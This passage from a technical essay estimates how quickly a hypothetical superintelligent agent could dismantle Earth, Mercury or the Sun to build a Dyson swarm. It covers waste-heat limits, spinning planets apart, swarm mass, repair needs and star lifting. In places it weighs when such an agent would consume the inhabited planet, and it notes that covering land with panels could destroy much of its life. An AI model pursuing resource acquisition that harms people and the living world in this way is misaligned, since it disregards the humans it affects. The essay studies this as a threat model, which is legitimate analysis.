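t = 4πGρ²R³ / 9σT⁴.

With a fixed area, the 9 would be a 15, so shrinkage makes every time longer by a factor of 5/3.

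| Surface temperature | Earth, fixed area | Earth, shrinking | Mercury, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 250,000 years | 410,000 years | 22,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 15,000 years | 26,000 years | 1,400 years |
| 3,000 K | 3,000 years | 5,100 years | 280 years |

For planets of the same density, the time needed grows as the cube of the radius. A planet half as wide as another has a quarter of the surface from which to radiate waste heat, but each kilogram also takes a quarter of the energy to lift. At the same temperature and with the same proportion of waste, both planets can therefore lose mass at the same rate, 3σT⁴/Gρ kilograms per second. For Earth at 1,000 K, this is about 460 million tonnes per second, and the rate stays constant as the planet shrinks. Mercury has nearly the same density and could lose mass about as fast, but it has only an eighteenth of Earth's mass, so dismantling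 it would take about an eighteenth as long.

An agent would get material much faster from many small bodies than from a single large one. Two planets of Earth's density can supply twice as much material per second as one, whatever their sizes. This rule doesn't hold for small asteroids, where lifting material takes almost no energy and refining it produces most of the heat, but the agent can refine the material elsewhere.

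Living things could not survive even the slowest schedule in the table. If waste heat added one percent to the energy that Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would warm by about 0.7 degrees before any feedback from clouds or water vapour. An agent that kept its waste heat to that level, and spent an equal amount of energy on lifting material, would need about six billion years to dismantle Earth, which is longer than the planet's current age of 4.5 billion years.

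#### The share that becomes waste

The times in the table are based on one joule of waste for each joule of lifting. They are proportional to that ratio, which could really be very different. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, up to nine joules could become heat for each joule of lifting, although some of that energy would end up in the chemical bonds of the finished products. At nine to one, dismantling Earth at 1,000 K would take 3.7 million years. If the machines wasted only one joule in a hundred, it would take about 4,100 years.

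Earth's own heat would add to the problem. Its interior is usually estimated to hold about 10^31 joules, a few percent of the planet's binding energy. As the agent dug down, it would expose layers that started out at thousands of degrees, though much of their heat would leave with the material. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that an agent might use the heat for power.

### Ways round the limit

An agent could reduce waste heat on the planet by launching raw rock and refining it in orbit, where it could build radiators as large as it likes. Wright and colleagues argue that the factories of a civilization using a star's whole output would need a radiating surface as large as a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit. Earth's surface has less than a five-hundred-millionth of that area. With refining moved to space, the only waste heat on the planet would come from receiving power and launching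 rock. Armstrong and Sandberg note that electromagnetic launchers with superconducting coils could in theory approach perfect efficiency. But superconductors must be kept cold, which would be difficult on ground at 1,000 K.

Launched rock can also carry heat away. A kilogram of molten rock at 2,000 K holds roughly 2 megajoules more than a kilogram of cold rock. On Mercury, where lifting a kilogram takes nine megajoules, this could remove about a fifth of the waste heat in the one-to-one case. On Earth, it would remove about 3 percent at first, and more as the planet shrank. Storing heat in the planet works even less well. Based on the essay's figure for how fast heat spreads through rock, heat would take about 16,000 years to travel one kilometre, and warming the whole Earth by 1,000 degrees would absorb only about 3 percent of the binding energy.

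#### Catching rock from orbit

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* proposes a "sky scoop", a satellite in the form of a heavy metal cup that would pass close to the surface at nearly escape velocity. A machine on the ground would throw rock only a few hundred metres up, and the cup would close around the rock and carry it off. The collision would turn a lot of energy into heat, giving an estimated efficiency of about one half, but the heat would be in the cup and could radiate away in space.

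Scooping up rock at escape velocity is one of the better ideas because the ground machinery would do very little work, but it is much easier at Mercury than at Earth. A scoop moving at Earth's escape velocity would hit the rock at 11 kilometres per second and release about 63 megajoules for every kilogram it caught. To keep its temperature from rising by more than about 600 degrees, it would have to weigh around a hundred times as much as its catch, whereas fifteen times would be enough at Mercury. Earth's atmosphere would also have to be removed first, since a scoop moving that fast near the ground would burn up. That would be a small part of the job, because the atmosphere has less than a millionth of Earth's mass. The proposal leaves open how large the scoops would have to be to survive the impact and how soon they could be used again.

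#### Building radiators above the planet

An agent could enlarge the surface that radiates heat instead of moving the heat source. A tall structure standing on a planet tends to collapse under its own weight, so the essay suggests orbital rings, bands of material that circle the planet fast enough to hold up stationary platforms above the ground. These platforms could carry a network of heat exchangers.

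A shell of radiators at ten times Earth's radius would have a hundred times Earth's surface area, so at the same temperature it could cut the dismantling time by a factor of a hundred. At one kilogram per square metre, the shell would weigh about a hundred-millionth as much as Earth. Getting the heat up to it would be harder. If a kilogram of coolant can carry 2 megajoules, and each joule of lifting produces a joule of waste heat, the agent would have to pump about 30 kilograms of coolant up to the radiators and back for each kilogram of rock it launched from the surface. Nothing in physics rules this out, but nobody has worked out a design, and the essay's author is unsure how much energy it would take to keep the rings stable.

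#### Spinning the planet apart

Another approach is to put energy into the planet's rotation. If a planet spins fast enough, material at its equator is effectively in orbit and drifts off. Dyson proposed this in a 1966 paper, and Freitas describes the method. The agent lays a net of electrical windings around the planet along its lines of latitude and runs a weak current through them to create a magnetic field. A stream of generators in orbit then pushes against the field. Each generator transfers some of its orbital momentum to the planet, which then spins a little faster.

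According to Freitas, Earth's equator would be ready to lift off if the planet rotated about once every 100 minutes, and reaching that speed would take 4 × 10^30 joules. That energy figure seems too low by a factor of ten, because a body with Earth's mass and internal structure has about 4 × 10^31 joules of rotational energy at that speed. The corrected figure is a fifth of Earth's binding energy. The agent would then have to keep adding energy as the planet came apart.

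Spinning avoids some of the heat problem, since the generators can be in space and the planet's rotation lifts the material. But resistance in the windings would still heat the ground, and friction would heat the interior as the planet changed shape. Spinning is also slow, taking tens of thousands of years for a planet like Jupiter, according to Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever Happened to Dyson Spheres*. In an interview recorded in 1998, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson said he had wanted to show that the laws of physics allow the idea and that aliens might have done it, but he wasn't recommending it.

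A planet spun this way might also split. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* predicts that Mercury would bulge and then become two bodies orbiting each other. Splitting would help with the heat, because two bodies can lose mass twice as fast as one. Separating a planet into equal halves and moving them far apart takes about 37 percent of its binding energy.

The same essay considers spinning Mercury up by shining the Sun's whole output on one side of the planet. Light exerts a slight pressure, and the author calculates that Mercury's equator would reach escape velocity in about 11 years. For Earth, it would take around 400 years just to reach the point where the equator lifts off. The method is inefficient because light carries a lot of energy for very little push. At the speeds involved, less than a thirty-thousandth of the light's energy would become motion. Mirrors on the planet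 would have to reflect almost all of the rest, absorbing no more than about one part in 13 million to keep Earth below 1,000 K.

#### Smashing, boiling and blasting

The remaining proposals, such as a large collision, accept that the planet will get extremely hot. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) notes that an impact between two planet-sized bodies can release enough energy to unbind one of them, and gives the impact that formed the Moon as an example. In that collision, though, the smaller body broke up. By the usual reconstruction, a body about the size of Mars hit the young Earth at a little over nine kilometres per second, which would have delivered only about an eighth of the energy needed to unbind Earth.

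*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers dropping Ceres on Mercury. On the easiest path from the asteroid belt, Ceres would bring less than a tenth of Mercury's binding energy, and much of that would become heat. The paper suggests one possible benefit, that the collision might free some material immediately and save years of early growth. A collision at the start doesn't solve the heat problem, which comes later, when the agent has plenty of power.

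Boiling the planet away is another option. The essay calculates that Mercury would reach about 97,000 K if it absorbed the Sun's whole output as heat. At that temperature, iron atoms move at 6 kilometres per second on average, faster than Mercury's escape velocity of 4.3 kilometres per second. The essay's proposal to aim sunlight at the planet with a mirror can't work, because no arrangement of mirrors can make a target hotter than the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K. An agent would have to convert the sunlight into electricity and beam the power to the planet.

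Even with beams, Earth would be a poor target. It has a larger surface than Mercury, so the same power would heat it to only about 60,000 K. Iron atoms would then move at an average of less than 5 kilometres per second, under half of Earth's escape velocity. The fastest atoms would escape and the expanding vapour would push outwards, but much of the power would leave as light. The agent would also have to catch a cloud of vapour spreading around the Sun, which is harder than collecting solid rock.

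With explosives, no machinery needs to stay on the ground. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests blasting off rock with shaped charges of antimatter, letting the surface cool, and returning for the next blast. The planet would lose heat faster between blasts than it could with working machines on it, because a surface above its melting point radiates quickly. Freitas considers blowing up a whole planet at once, perhaps with an antimatter asteroid six kilometres wide. An agent would have to make the antimatter, which takes at least half as much energy as the explosion releases. It could make the antimatter in space, where waste heat is easy to shed. But a blast also heats and scatters rock, and any rock that left too slowly would fall back.

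#### What an agent with a swarm could manage

Some of these methods could greatly loosen the heat limit, but none removes it. Refining in space is the most dependable because it needs no new kind of machine. If refining is moved off the planet and the machinery on the ground wastes 10% of its energy, dismantling Earth would take about 45,000 years at 1,000 K, or 2,800 years at 2,000 K. If the machinery wastes only 1%, it would take about 4,100 years at 1,000 K, or 260 years at 2,000 K. At 2,000 K, however, the machines would have to work while floating on molten rock, and the best efficiencies may be impossible. Large radiators or orbital scoops could shorten the job further.

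The fastest of these cases would take about a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, and the others would take far less. An agent that already had a Dyson swarm could easily supply that power, but it would still wait centuries or millennia for most of Earth's material. Under the same conditions, it could dismantle Mercury in an eighteenth of the time.

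## Does collecting a star's light require the inhabited planet's material?

An agent could catch nearly all of the Sun's light without using any of Earth. It would need about half of Mercury's mass to build fairly heavy collectors, or less than half of the largest asteroid's mass to build very thin ones. But while the swarm was growing, the agent would still gain by turning Earth's rock into collectors, because each kilogram would soon supply more energy than it took to launch.

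### How much a swarm weighs

A swarm's mass is its area multiplied by its mass per square metre. To catch all of a star's light, collectors at distance *a* must cover a sphere of area 4πa², so their total mass is

M = 4πa²μ,

where μ is the mass of one square metre of collector. At Earth's distance from the Sun, the sphere's area is 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. Each kilogram per square metre therefore adds 2.8 × 10^23 kilograms to the swarm, or about 5 percent of Earth's mass. At half that distance, the same design would need only a quarter as much material.

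The heaviest designs are habitats. Dyson's shell, which would use up Jupiter, works out at about 1,700 kilograms per square metre. In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, Lacki (2016) assumes habitats about as heavy per square metre as a building's wall, and estimates that enclosing the Sun with them would take 60 Earth masses. His later paper, *Ground to Dust*, gives 47 Earth masses, which is what the formula yields at Earth's distance from the Sun.

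Most of the matter in stars and giant planets is hydrogen and helium, which Lacki points out are of little use for building habitats. The Sun's four giant planets together contain only about 60 to 100 Earth masses of heavier elements. Around a red giant, which is hundreds of times brighter than the Sun, a shell of habitats could weigh as much as the star, and the builders would have to make heavy elements in fusion reactors the size of small stars. An agent that wanted habitats would have a use for every rocky planet it found, though Earth would supply only about 2 percent of the material needed around the Sun.

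Collectors can be far lighter because they don't need walls. Armstrong and Sandberg note that they also don't need much strength if they orbit separately, since no large forces act inside the swarm. Carrigan mentions thin silicon chips, solar panels and carbon nanotubes as possible materials. *Dyson Spheres* shows that a star exerts no net pull on a uniform solid shell around it, so nothing would stop such a shell from drifting into the star.

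Wright estimates in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) that a shell of rock or silicon one centimetre thick around the Sun at Earth's distance would take roughly one Earth mass. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) estimates that a one-millimetre layer as dense as water would take about a twentieth of an Earth mass. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to half a millimetre of iron, but expect the real structure to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. The film alone would weigh eight grams per square metre.

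Sunlight pushes outwards on whatever absorbs it, which limits how thin a collector can be. At about 0.77 grams per square metre, this push cancels the Sun's gravity, and anything lighter would blow away. The limit is the same at every distance from the Sun, because light and gravity both weaken with the square of the distance.

Some proposed Dyson swarms are far smaller. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) proposes building 5.5 billion satellites on Mars and launching them into orbit around it with electromagnetic launchers. The satellites would supply the 18 trillion watts that humanity used in 2019, about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output.

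| Design | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Mass per square metre | Total mass (Earth = 1) | About as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson's habitat shell, 2–3 m thick | 2 | 1,700 kg | 318 | Jupiter |
| Habitats with ordinary walls | 1 | 1,000 kg | 47 | half or more of the giant planets' heavy elements |
| Solid layer, 1 cm thick | 1 | 21 kg | 1 | Earth |
| Layer as dense as water, 1 mm thick | 1 | 1 kg | 0.05 | most of Mercury |
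| Collectors built from Mercury | 0.39 | 3.92 kg | 0.028 | half of Mercury |
| Iron film without its frame | 0.39 | 8 g | 0.00006 | a third of Ceres |
| Lightest film that stays in place | 1 | 0.77 g | 0.00004 | a quarter of Ceres |
| Mars-built satellites for humanity's power use | in orbit around Mars | – | 10^-12, at one tonne per satellite | an asteroid 1.6 km across |

The masses of the two films are lower limits, since a working swarm would also need frames, wiring and machinery to convert the light. But even if these extra parts weighed ten times as much as the iron film, the whole swarm would weigh less than twice as much as the asteroid belt.

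Collecting all the light of most stars would take less material than collecting the Sun's, because most stars are dimmer and a swarm's area at a given temperature is proportional to its star's luminosity. Suppose a red dwarf is 1,100 times dimmer than the Sun, and collectors with a mass of 3.92 kilograms per square metre orbit it where they get as much light as Earth does. The complete swarm would have less than half the mass of the Sun's asteroid belt.

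### How soon a kilogram repays its launch

A kilogram of rock is worth launching for its energy if the collector made from it returns more than the agent spent. The time this takes is

t = Eμ / ηS,

where E is the energy spent on each kilogram, η is the fraction of sunlight that the collector turns into usable power, and S is the sunlight falling on each square metre.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, obtaining a kilogram of material from Mercury takes 90 megajoules, of which only 9 go into lifting it. That kilogram makes about a quarter of a square metre of collector. At one-third efficiency near Mercury's orbit, the collector supplies about 770 watts, enough to replace the 90 megajoules in 32 hours.

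Under the same assumptions, removing a kilogram of material from Earth takes 630 megajoules. As a collector at Earth's distance from the Sun, that kilogram supplies 116 watts, so it takes 63 days to supply the energy used to remove it. If half the rock is unsuitable for collectors, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, both times double.

These times start when the collector begins to work. With the model's five-year wait for processing and placement included, the first kilogram from either planet would take a little over five years to return the energy spent on it. Mercury's advantage is that each joule spent there yields about 47 times as much power afterwards as a joule spent on Earth.

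The estimate of 63 days is probably too long. It comes from multiplying the energy for lifting by ten, which implies that refining a kilogram of rock takes seven times as much energy on Earth as on Mercury. If refining and losses instead take 81 megajoules per kilogram everywhere, as in the Mercury model, a kilogram from Earth requires 144 megajoules in total and collects that much energy in about two weeks.

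The time is also proportional to the collector's weight per square metre. Earth rock made into the eight-gram film would recover this energy in under an hour. The same rock made into a habitat wall weighing a tonne per square metre would take about ten years, even if the wall collected light just as efficiently.

While some of the star's light is still uncollected, collectors built from the inhabited planet's rock can capture more energy than it takes to build them. Whether the AI gains overall at that stage depends on whether the same machines could yield a larger energy surplus elsewhere.

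### When the light runs out

Once the swarm catches all the light, another collector adds no energy because it only shades an existing one. In practice, the gain from each added collector would shrink gradually. If collectors are scattered at random, enough of them to form one full layer would still let 37 percent of the light through the gaps. Three layers' worth would let through 5 percent, and five would let through 0.7 percent. Wright expects a complete swarm to have an optical depth of several, or several layers' worth of material.

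Later layers take longer to return the energy spent on them because they catch only the light that earlier layers miss. After three layers, a kilogram from Earth would need about ten months instead of two weeks, and after five it would need about six years. An agent that plans to use the star for billions of years would still gain energy. But five layers of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors near Mercury's orbit would have a total mass of only 0.14 Earths, and Venus could supply that several times over. The builder could also avoid most of the extra layers by steering collectors into the gaps.

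A builder could get more work from the same starlight by moving the swarm outwards. All the energy a swarm absorbs must eventually leave as heat, and a larger swarm can radiate it at a lower temperature. An ideal engine can turn at most about 1 − T/5,800 of the starlight into work, where T is the temperature in kelvin at which the swarm radiates its heat. A swarm at Mercury's distance would be at about 630 K, which gives a limit of 89 percent. At Earth's distance, the limit is 93 percent, but the swarm would need nearly seven times as much material.

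Wright concludes that a small, hot swarm of collectors is generally the best use of mass, and that nested shells running on one another's waste heat offer little or no advantage. At a fifth of Earth's distance from the Sun, the efficiency limit is still 85 percent, and a swarm of collectors with a mass of 3.92 kilograms per square metre would need only 60 percent of the Moon's mass.

An agent with heavy collectors could need Earth's rock if it wanted the last few percent of efficiency. Raising the efficiency limit from 93 to 97 percent means moving the swarm to four times Earth's distance from the Sun, where a swarm of the same collectors would weigh about three Earth masses. All the solid bodies in the Solar System, including Earth, total only 2.1 Earth masses. But at that distance, a swarm made of film weighing eight grams per square meter would need only half the Moon's mass, plus the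 mass of its frame, so an agent that could make such film would have little reason to dismantle a planet for heavier collectors.

### Which bodies a builder would take first

Launching rock from a deep gravity well takes a lot of energy, but a collector's distance from the star can matter more. The table shows how long a collector made from each body's material takes to gather the energy used to lift and process that material, if it stays at that body's distance from the Sun. The calculation assumes that collectors have a mass of 3.92 kilograms per square metre and that refining and losses add 81 megajoules per kilogram to the lifting energy.

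| Source | Energy spent per kg | Sunlight per square metre | Time to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 90 MJ | 9,100 W | 1.3 days |
| Venus | 135 MJ | 2,600 W | 7 days |
| The Moon | 84 MJ | 1,360 W | 8 days |
| **Earth** | **144 MJ** | **1,360 W** | **14 days** |
| Mars | 94 MJ | 590 W | 22 days |
| An asteroid in the main belt | 81 MJ | 190 W | 59 days |

Earth ranks fourth, ahead of Mars and the asteroids. Material from both Earth and the asteroids does better if the builder moves it inwards. Near Mercury's orbit, a kilogram from Earth would collect as much energy as was spent on it in about 3.3 days, and one from the asteroid belt in about 3.6, if the transfer between orbits wasted no energy. Earth's gravity is therefore a fairly small handicap for making collectors. A builder wouldn't need Earth mainly because Mercury is better placed and has enough rock for the whole swarm.

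Smith ranks the planets differently and chooses Mars. He rules out the four giant planets because they have no solid surface, get little sunlight and have little metal or rock. He rejects Venus for its heat and crushing atmosphere, and Earth for its gravity, its air and the people who live there. He prefers Mars to Mercury, the only other planet left, mostly because spacecraft and human workers could reach Mars more easily and because electronics would last longer in the cold.

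Those reasons would matter much less to a superintelligence that didn't need human workers. Smith also understates how much sunlight Mars receives, because he puts it 1.88 times as far from the Sun as Earth. That number is the length of Mars's year in Earth years, and the correct distance is 1.52 times Earth's. He also overstates how much of Earth's material a swarm would need. He writes that a centimetre-thick swarm big enough to meet humanity's needs would lower all land on Earth by 2.9 metres, but by his own figure for the swarm's area, it would lower the land by about a thousandth of a millimetre.

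Composition could change the order slightly. By Smith's figures, Mercury's crust is only 1 percent iron, while Mars's is 14 percent. Most of Mercury's iron is in its core, which a builder would reach late. Armstrong and Sandberg recognize this and suggest that the first collectors might contain less iron. Mercury's crust is nearly 30 percent silicon, so a builder could start with solar cells.

The heat limit gives a stronger reason to use more than one planet. It limits large and small planets to similar rates of supply, so a builder that wanted material quickly would mine several at once. Earth would add only about a fifth to the combined rate of supply from Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon.

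But the builder could save far more time by making its collectors thinner. At 1,000 K, with a joule of waste heat for each joule spent on lifting, Mercury alone could supply the iron film for a complete swarm in about 23 years, or 46 if half its rock were unsuitable. Supplying collectors of 3.92 kilograms per square metre would take about 22,000 years.

At another star, how early the agent would turn to the inhabited planet for material depends on the planet's neighbours. Any rocky planets closer in get more light and would probably come first. If the inhabited planet is the innermost rocky one, it could be the best source of collector material in the system, and the agent would leave it alone only if the smaller bodies were enough. With thin-film collectors they probably would be, unless the system had much less loose rock than the Solar System has.

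### Starting on an asteroid or on the planet itself

A probe that starts on an asteroid can send new machines wherever they would be most useful, using few resources. If the asteroid was far from the star, the probe's collectors would gather energy slowly, but the probe could launch the next generation of machines towards a planet like Mercury without landing on the inhabited one.

An AI whose factories were already on Earth could start by launching very little. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as an upper limit for the mass of a self-copying machine. Even if its launchers wasted 99 percent of their energy, the AI could launch that much out of Earth's gravity with the energy humanity uses in about three minutes. Once the machine was working on the Moon or Mercury, it could make nearly everything else from local rock.

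The AI might still expand on Earth first if its launchers were inefficient. Averaged over day and night, the ground gets only about an eighth as much sunlight per square metre as a panel in space that always faces the Sun. At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, a panel on the ground would take about two months to collect the energy used to refine its material. A launched panel would take two weeks to collect the energy used for both refining and an efficient launch, but nearly two years if the launcher were only 1 percent efficient.

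An AI would do better to build on the ground until it had good launchers, and then to build in space. While building on the ground, it could cover land with panels and factories and destroy much of the life there, yet use a negligible part of Earth's mass.

### Keeping the swarm in repair

A swarm also needs upkeep, which could renew demand for the planet's material after the swarm is complete. The main danger is collisions. Two circular orbits of the same size around the same star always cross at two points, so collectors can avoid one another only if each ring orbits at its own distance from the star or if the collectors time their crossings. *Ground to Dust* estimates what would happen to a complete swarm at Earth's distance if its orbits became random. At first, each collector would be hit about once every two months, but the debris would hit other collectors and make more debris, breaking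 up the swarm in about two days.

The fragments do so much damage because they move fast. A collision at about 0.3 kilometres per second is enough to break up an ordinary satellite, and objects at Earth's distance from the Sun orbit at 30 kilometres per second. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also concludes that a full swarm with random orbits would destroy itself immediately if left alone.

Jupiter's gravity alone could wreck an untended swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun within a few hundred thousand years, but an agent still using its swarm would maintain it. *Ground to Dust* calculates that collectors could correct their orbits by reflecting sunlight, without using fuel. At Earth's distance, this could change the speed of a habitat weighing a tonne per square metre by up to 140 metres per second every thousand years. A collector weighing 3.92 kilograms per square metre could change its speed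 by about 36 metres per second every year, which is far more than it would need. The agent therefore wouldn't have to remove Earth to protect the swarm.

Some collisions would happen anyway. The agent could make new collectors from the larger fragments, but sunlight would blow dust grains less than about 0.4 micrometres in radius out of the system. *Ground to Dust* suggests that builders might replace the lost material by mining solid bodies.

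The amount of replacement material the collectors would need depends on how quickly the swarm loses mass, which nobody knows. If half of its rock was suitable, Venus could replace all of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors about 15 times. If the swarm lost a millionth of its mass each year, Venus would last about 15 million years, and Earth would provide another 18 million. The Sun will keep shining steadily for around five billion years, so at that rate of loss the agent would eventually want Earth's rock, and each kilogram would still collect as much energy as its launch used within weeks. Venus would last as long as the Sun only if the swarm lost no more than about one part in 340 million of its mass each year.

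Venus has enough material to replace the whole swarm more than 7,000 times if the swarm is made of eight-gram film. Even if the swarm lost one part in a million each year, Venus could supply replacements for longer than the Sun will last.

Maintaining the swarm could also threaten the planet by accident. *Ground to Dust* raises the possibility that self-copying machines that mine solid bodies for replacement parts might evolve to ignore the swarm and let it fall apart. Such machines could consume an inhabited planet even if the agent that built them had no use for its rock.

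## What is the planet's matter worth once the star's light is collected?

The value of a planet's matter depends on what the agent runs short of next. If it can only use starlight, it has little use for another planet. If it needs material for computers, memory or radiators, the planet's rock has some value, although the star contains far more of the same elements. If it can turn any matter into energy, a planet would yield many millions of times the energy needed to dismantle it.

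### An agent that runs on starlight

Once a swarm of collectors catches all the Sun's light, more collectors capture no more energy, and rock is useful mainly for repairs. Dismantling Earth would give the agent little more than repair material, which Venus could also supply for a very long time.

But a star's light carries only a small part of the energy in its mass. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into light over its life. An agent that wants more must either compute with the remaining matter or find a more efficient way to turn it into energy.

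### Computers that need mass more than power

*On Eating the Sun* argues that a superintelligence would turn at least half of the Sun's mass into computers and other machines, probably within 10,000 years. Its reasoning is that a fast computer must contain a lot of energy but need not use up much to run.

The first half of that reasoning relies on a limit that Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derives from quantum mechanics. Each step of a computation changes a physical system from one distinguishable state to another. A system with average energy E needs at least a time πħ/2E to do this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most

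2E / πħ

operations per second. Dividing the energy among many slow parts or a few fast ones gives the same total. If all the rest-mass energy of one kilogram went into computing, the limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Twice the mass would allow twice as many.

The second half relies on reversible computing. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. A step that erases nothing, such as flipping a bit, has no such minimum. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only such steps. Such a computer can draw energy from a battery for each step and then return it.

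Together, these results suggest that an agent with plenty of power would still want more mass. But Lloyd's example shows that power could run out first. A one-kilogram computer at the limit would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, and it would have to erase information to correct its errors. Lloyd finds that even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, this would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's whole output.

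A less extreme machine would store one bit on each atomic nucleus and compute with the ordinary forces between nuclei and electrons. Lloyd puts the limit on its speed at about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. If it ran at room temperature and made one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 3 billion watts per kilogram. The Sun could then power only about 10^17 kilograms of such computers, roughly the mass of an asteroid 45 kilometres across. To run an Earth mass of them at full speed on sunlight, the agent would have to reduce the error rate to about two in a billion billion operations.

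#### How much an extra planet would add

The agent could also run its computers more slowly. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on ‘The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi’s paradox’*, point out that even reversible computers lose energy to a kind of friction, and that the loss per operation is proportional to speed. If an agent has a fixed power supply P and a mass M of computers, and friction is the main loss, its total computing speed is therefore proportional to √(PM). Doubling the mass increases total speed by 41 percent, because each machine can run more slowly and waste less energy per operation.

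By this rule, an agent that had used every solid body except Earth could compute about 38 percent faster by adding Earth. If it had already mined about 80 Earth masses of heavy elements from the giant planets, adding Earth would increase its speed by only about 0.6 percent. The gains eventually stop because errors build up with time, and at some point running more machines more slowly uses more energy on error correction than it saves in friction.

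Rock could also be used for memory, whose capacity grows in direct proportion to mass. At one bit per nucleus, Earth could store roughly 10^50 bits, and cold, heavy storage needs little error correction. Using rock for radiators brings much smaller returns. In the formula Sandberg and colleagues use, a computer's working temperature falls with the fourth root of its radiating area. Doubling the area makes the computer 16 percent cooler, so it can erase 19 percent more bits with the same power.

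An agent that wants as much memory as possible therefore has the strongest of these reasons to use Earth as material, but that doesn't mean the material has to come from Earth.

### Getting the material from the Sun

Star lifting, the proposed removal of matter from a star, would give an agent access to about 4,700 Earth masses of heavy elements in the Sun. One method is to heat small areas of the Sun's surface with concentrated sunlight or lasers until the gas there is hot enough to escape. A ring of particle accelerators around the Sun could then create a magnetic field that guides the gas into two jets, where other machines would collect it.

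*Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) takes the minimum energy needed to lift a kilogram of gas from the Sun to be GM/R, where M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. This is 1.9 × 10^11 joules, about 3,000 times the energy needed to lift a kilogram from Earth's surface. Only about 1.4 percent of the lifted gas is heavy elements, so obtaining a kilogram of them takes about 1.4 × 10^13 joules, some 200,000 times as much as lifting a kilogram from Earth.

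Extracting matter from the giant planets takes much less energy. The table uses the escape energies in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026), except for the Sun's, which is about ten times too low in that paper. The table assumes that the agent lifts each body's gas along with its heavy elements.

| Source | Energy to lift 1 kg | Heavy elements in that kilogram | Energy per kg of heavy elements | Compared with Earth |
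|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earth** | **63 MJ** | **all of it** | **63 MJ** | **1** |
| Uranus | 230 MJ | over 80% | about 280 MJ | 4 times |
| Neptune | 280 MJ | over 80% | about 340 MJ | 5 times |
| Saturn | 650 MJ | 17–27% | 2,400–3,700 MJ | 40–60 times |
| Jupiter | 1,800 MJ | 6–14% | 13,000–32,000 MJ | 200–500 times |
| Sun | 190,000 MJ | 1.4% | 14 million MJ | 220,000 times |

Uranus and Neptune together have about 25 Earth masses of heavy elements, although an unknown fraction of that is ice. An agent that had run out of small bodies could get far more material from them than from Earth, but each kilogram would take four or five times as much energy.

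#### Why the Sun's gravity may not matter

Star lifting takes an enormous amount of energy for each kilogram of heavy elements it yields, but about three quarters of the lifted gas is hydrogen, which the agent could use as fuel. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 percent of its rest-mass energy, or 6.4 × 10^14 joules per kilogram. The hydrogen in one kilogram of solar gas could therefore release about 2,500 times the energy needed to lift the gas, so fusing a third of a gram would be enough to lift it.

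Removing gas from the Sun would be worthwhile even with inefficient equipment. Scoggins and Kipping cite Gregory Matloff's proposal to drive the gas off with lasers, which would take about 100 times the minimum energy. The hydrogen would still return 25 times the energy used.

But the agent would need a reactor that nobody knows how to build. Ordinary hydrogen fuses so slowly that even the centre of the Sun produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre. Harry suggests that reactors in the giant planets could instead fuse three helium nuclei into carbon, which then absorbs two hydrogen nuclei and becomes nitrogen. This reaction releases 1.3 × 10^14 joules per kilogram of fuel. Solar gas has enough helium for it to return about 190 times the minimum lifting energy, or about twice the energy Matloff's lasers would use.

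Stopping the reaction at carbon would also give the agent building material. Each kilogram of solar gas would yield about 240 grams of carbon, 17 times the mass of the heavy elements already in the gas. The reaction would still release about 70 times the minimum energy needed to lift the gas. Carbon can't replace every element in a planet, but it can become diamond, fibres and some kinds of electronics. An agent with such reactors would be short of heavy elements only while it was building the reactors.

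#### How long star lifting would take

A reader of *On Eating the Sun* objected that the Sun's binding energy equals about 20 million years of its output, which seems to rule out dismantling it in 10,000 years. The formula for a uniform ball gives 19 million years. The Sun's matter is concentrated towards the centre, which raises the figure to roughly 50 million, but heat already in the gas would supply about half of that, leaving roughly 25 million, close to the reader's estimate.

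The essay's author replied that computers need mass to exist more than they need energy to run. That gives a reason to want the Sun's matter but doesn't explain how to lift it. Other readers gave a better answer by suggesting that the lifted hydrogen could fuel the work. Fusing about 0.05 percent of the Sun's mass would release enough energy to lift the rest, and each new reactor could help lift material for more reactors.

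One hypothetical fusion reactor produces 10^11 watts and weighs a thousand tonnes. Matching the Sun's output would take about four million billion of these, which together would weigh about one percent as much as Mercury. But finishing the job in 10,000 years would take about 2,000 times the Sun's output, and the reactors would then weigh more than Earth. If they also released an equal amount of energy as waste heat, a surface at Earth's distance from the Sun would reach about 1,900 K. Fusion could finish the job in much less than 20 million years, but 10,000 years looks optimistic.

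An agent that only wanted to replace Earth's material could get one Earth mass of heavy elements by lifting 71 Earth masses of gas from the Sun, or 0.02 percent of the Sun's mass. This would take at least about 6,700 years of the Sun's total energy output, or about 670,000 years of that output using Matloff's lasers.

Dismantling Earth could take tens or hundreds of thousands of years because of the waste heat it would produce. Star lifting, the removal of matter from a star, puts its waste heat into gas that is already hot and leaving the Sun, so an agent with enough spare power might get an Earth mass of heavy elements from the Sun sooner than from Earth.

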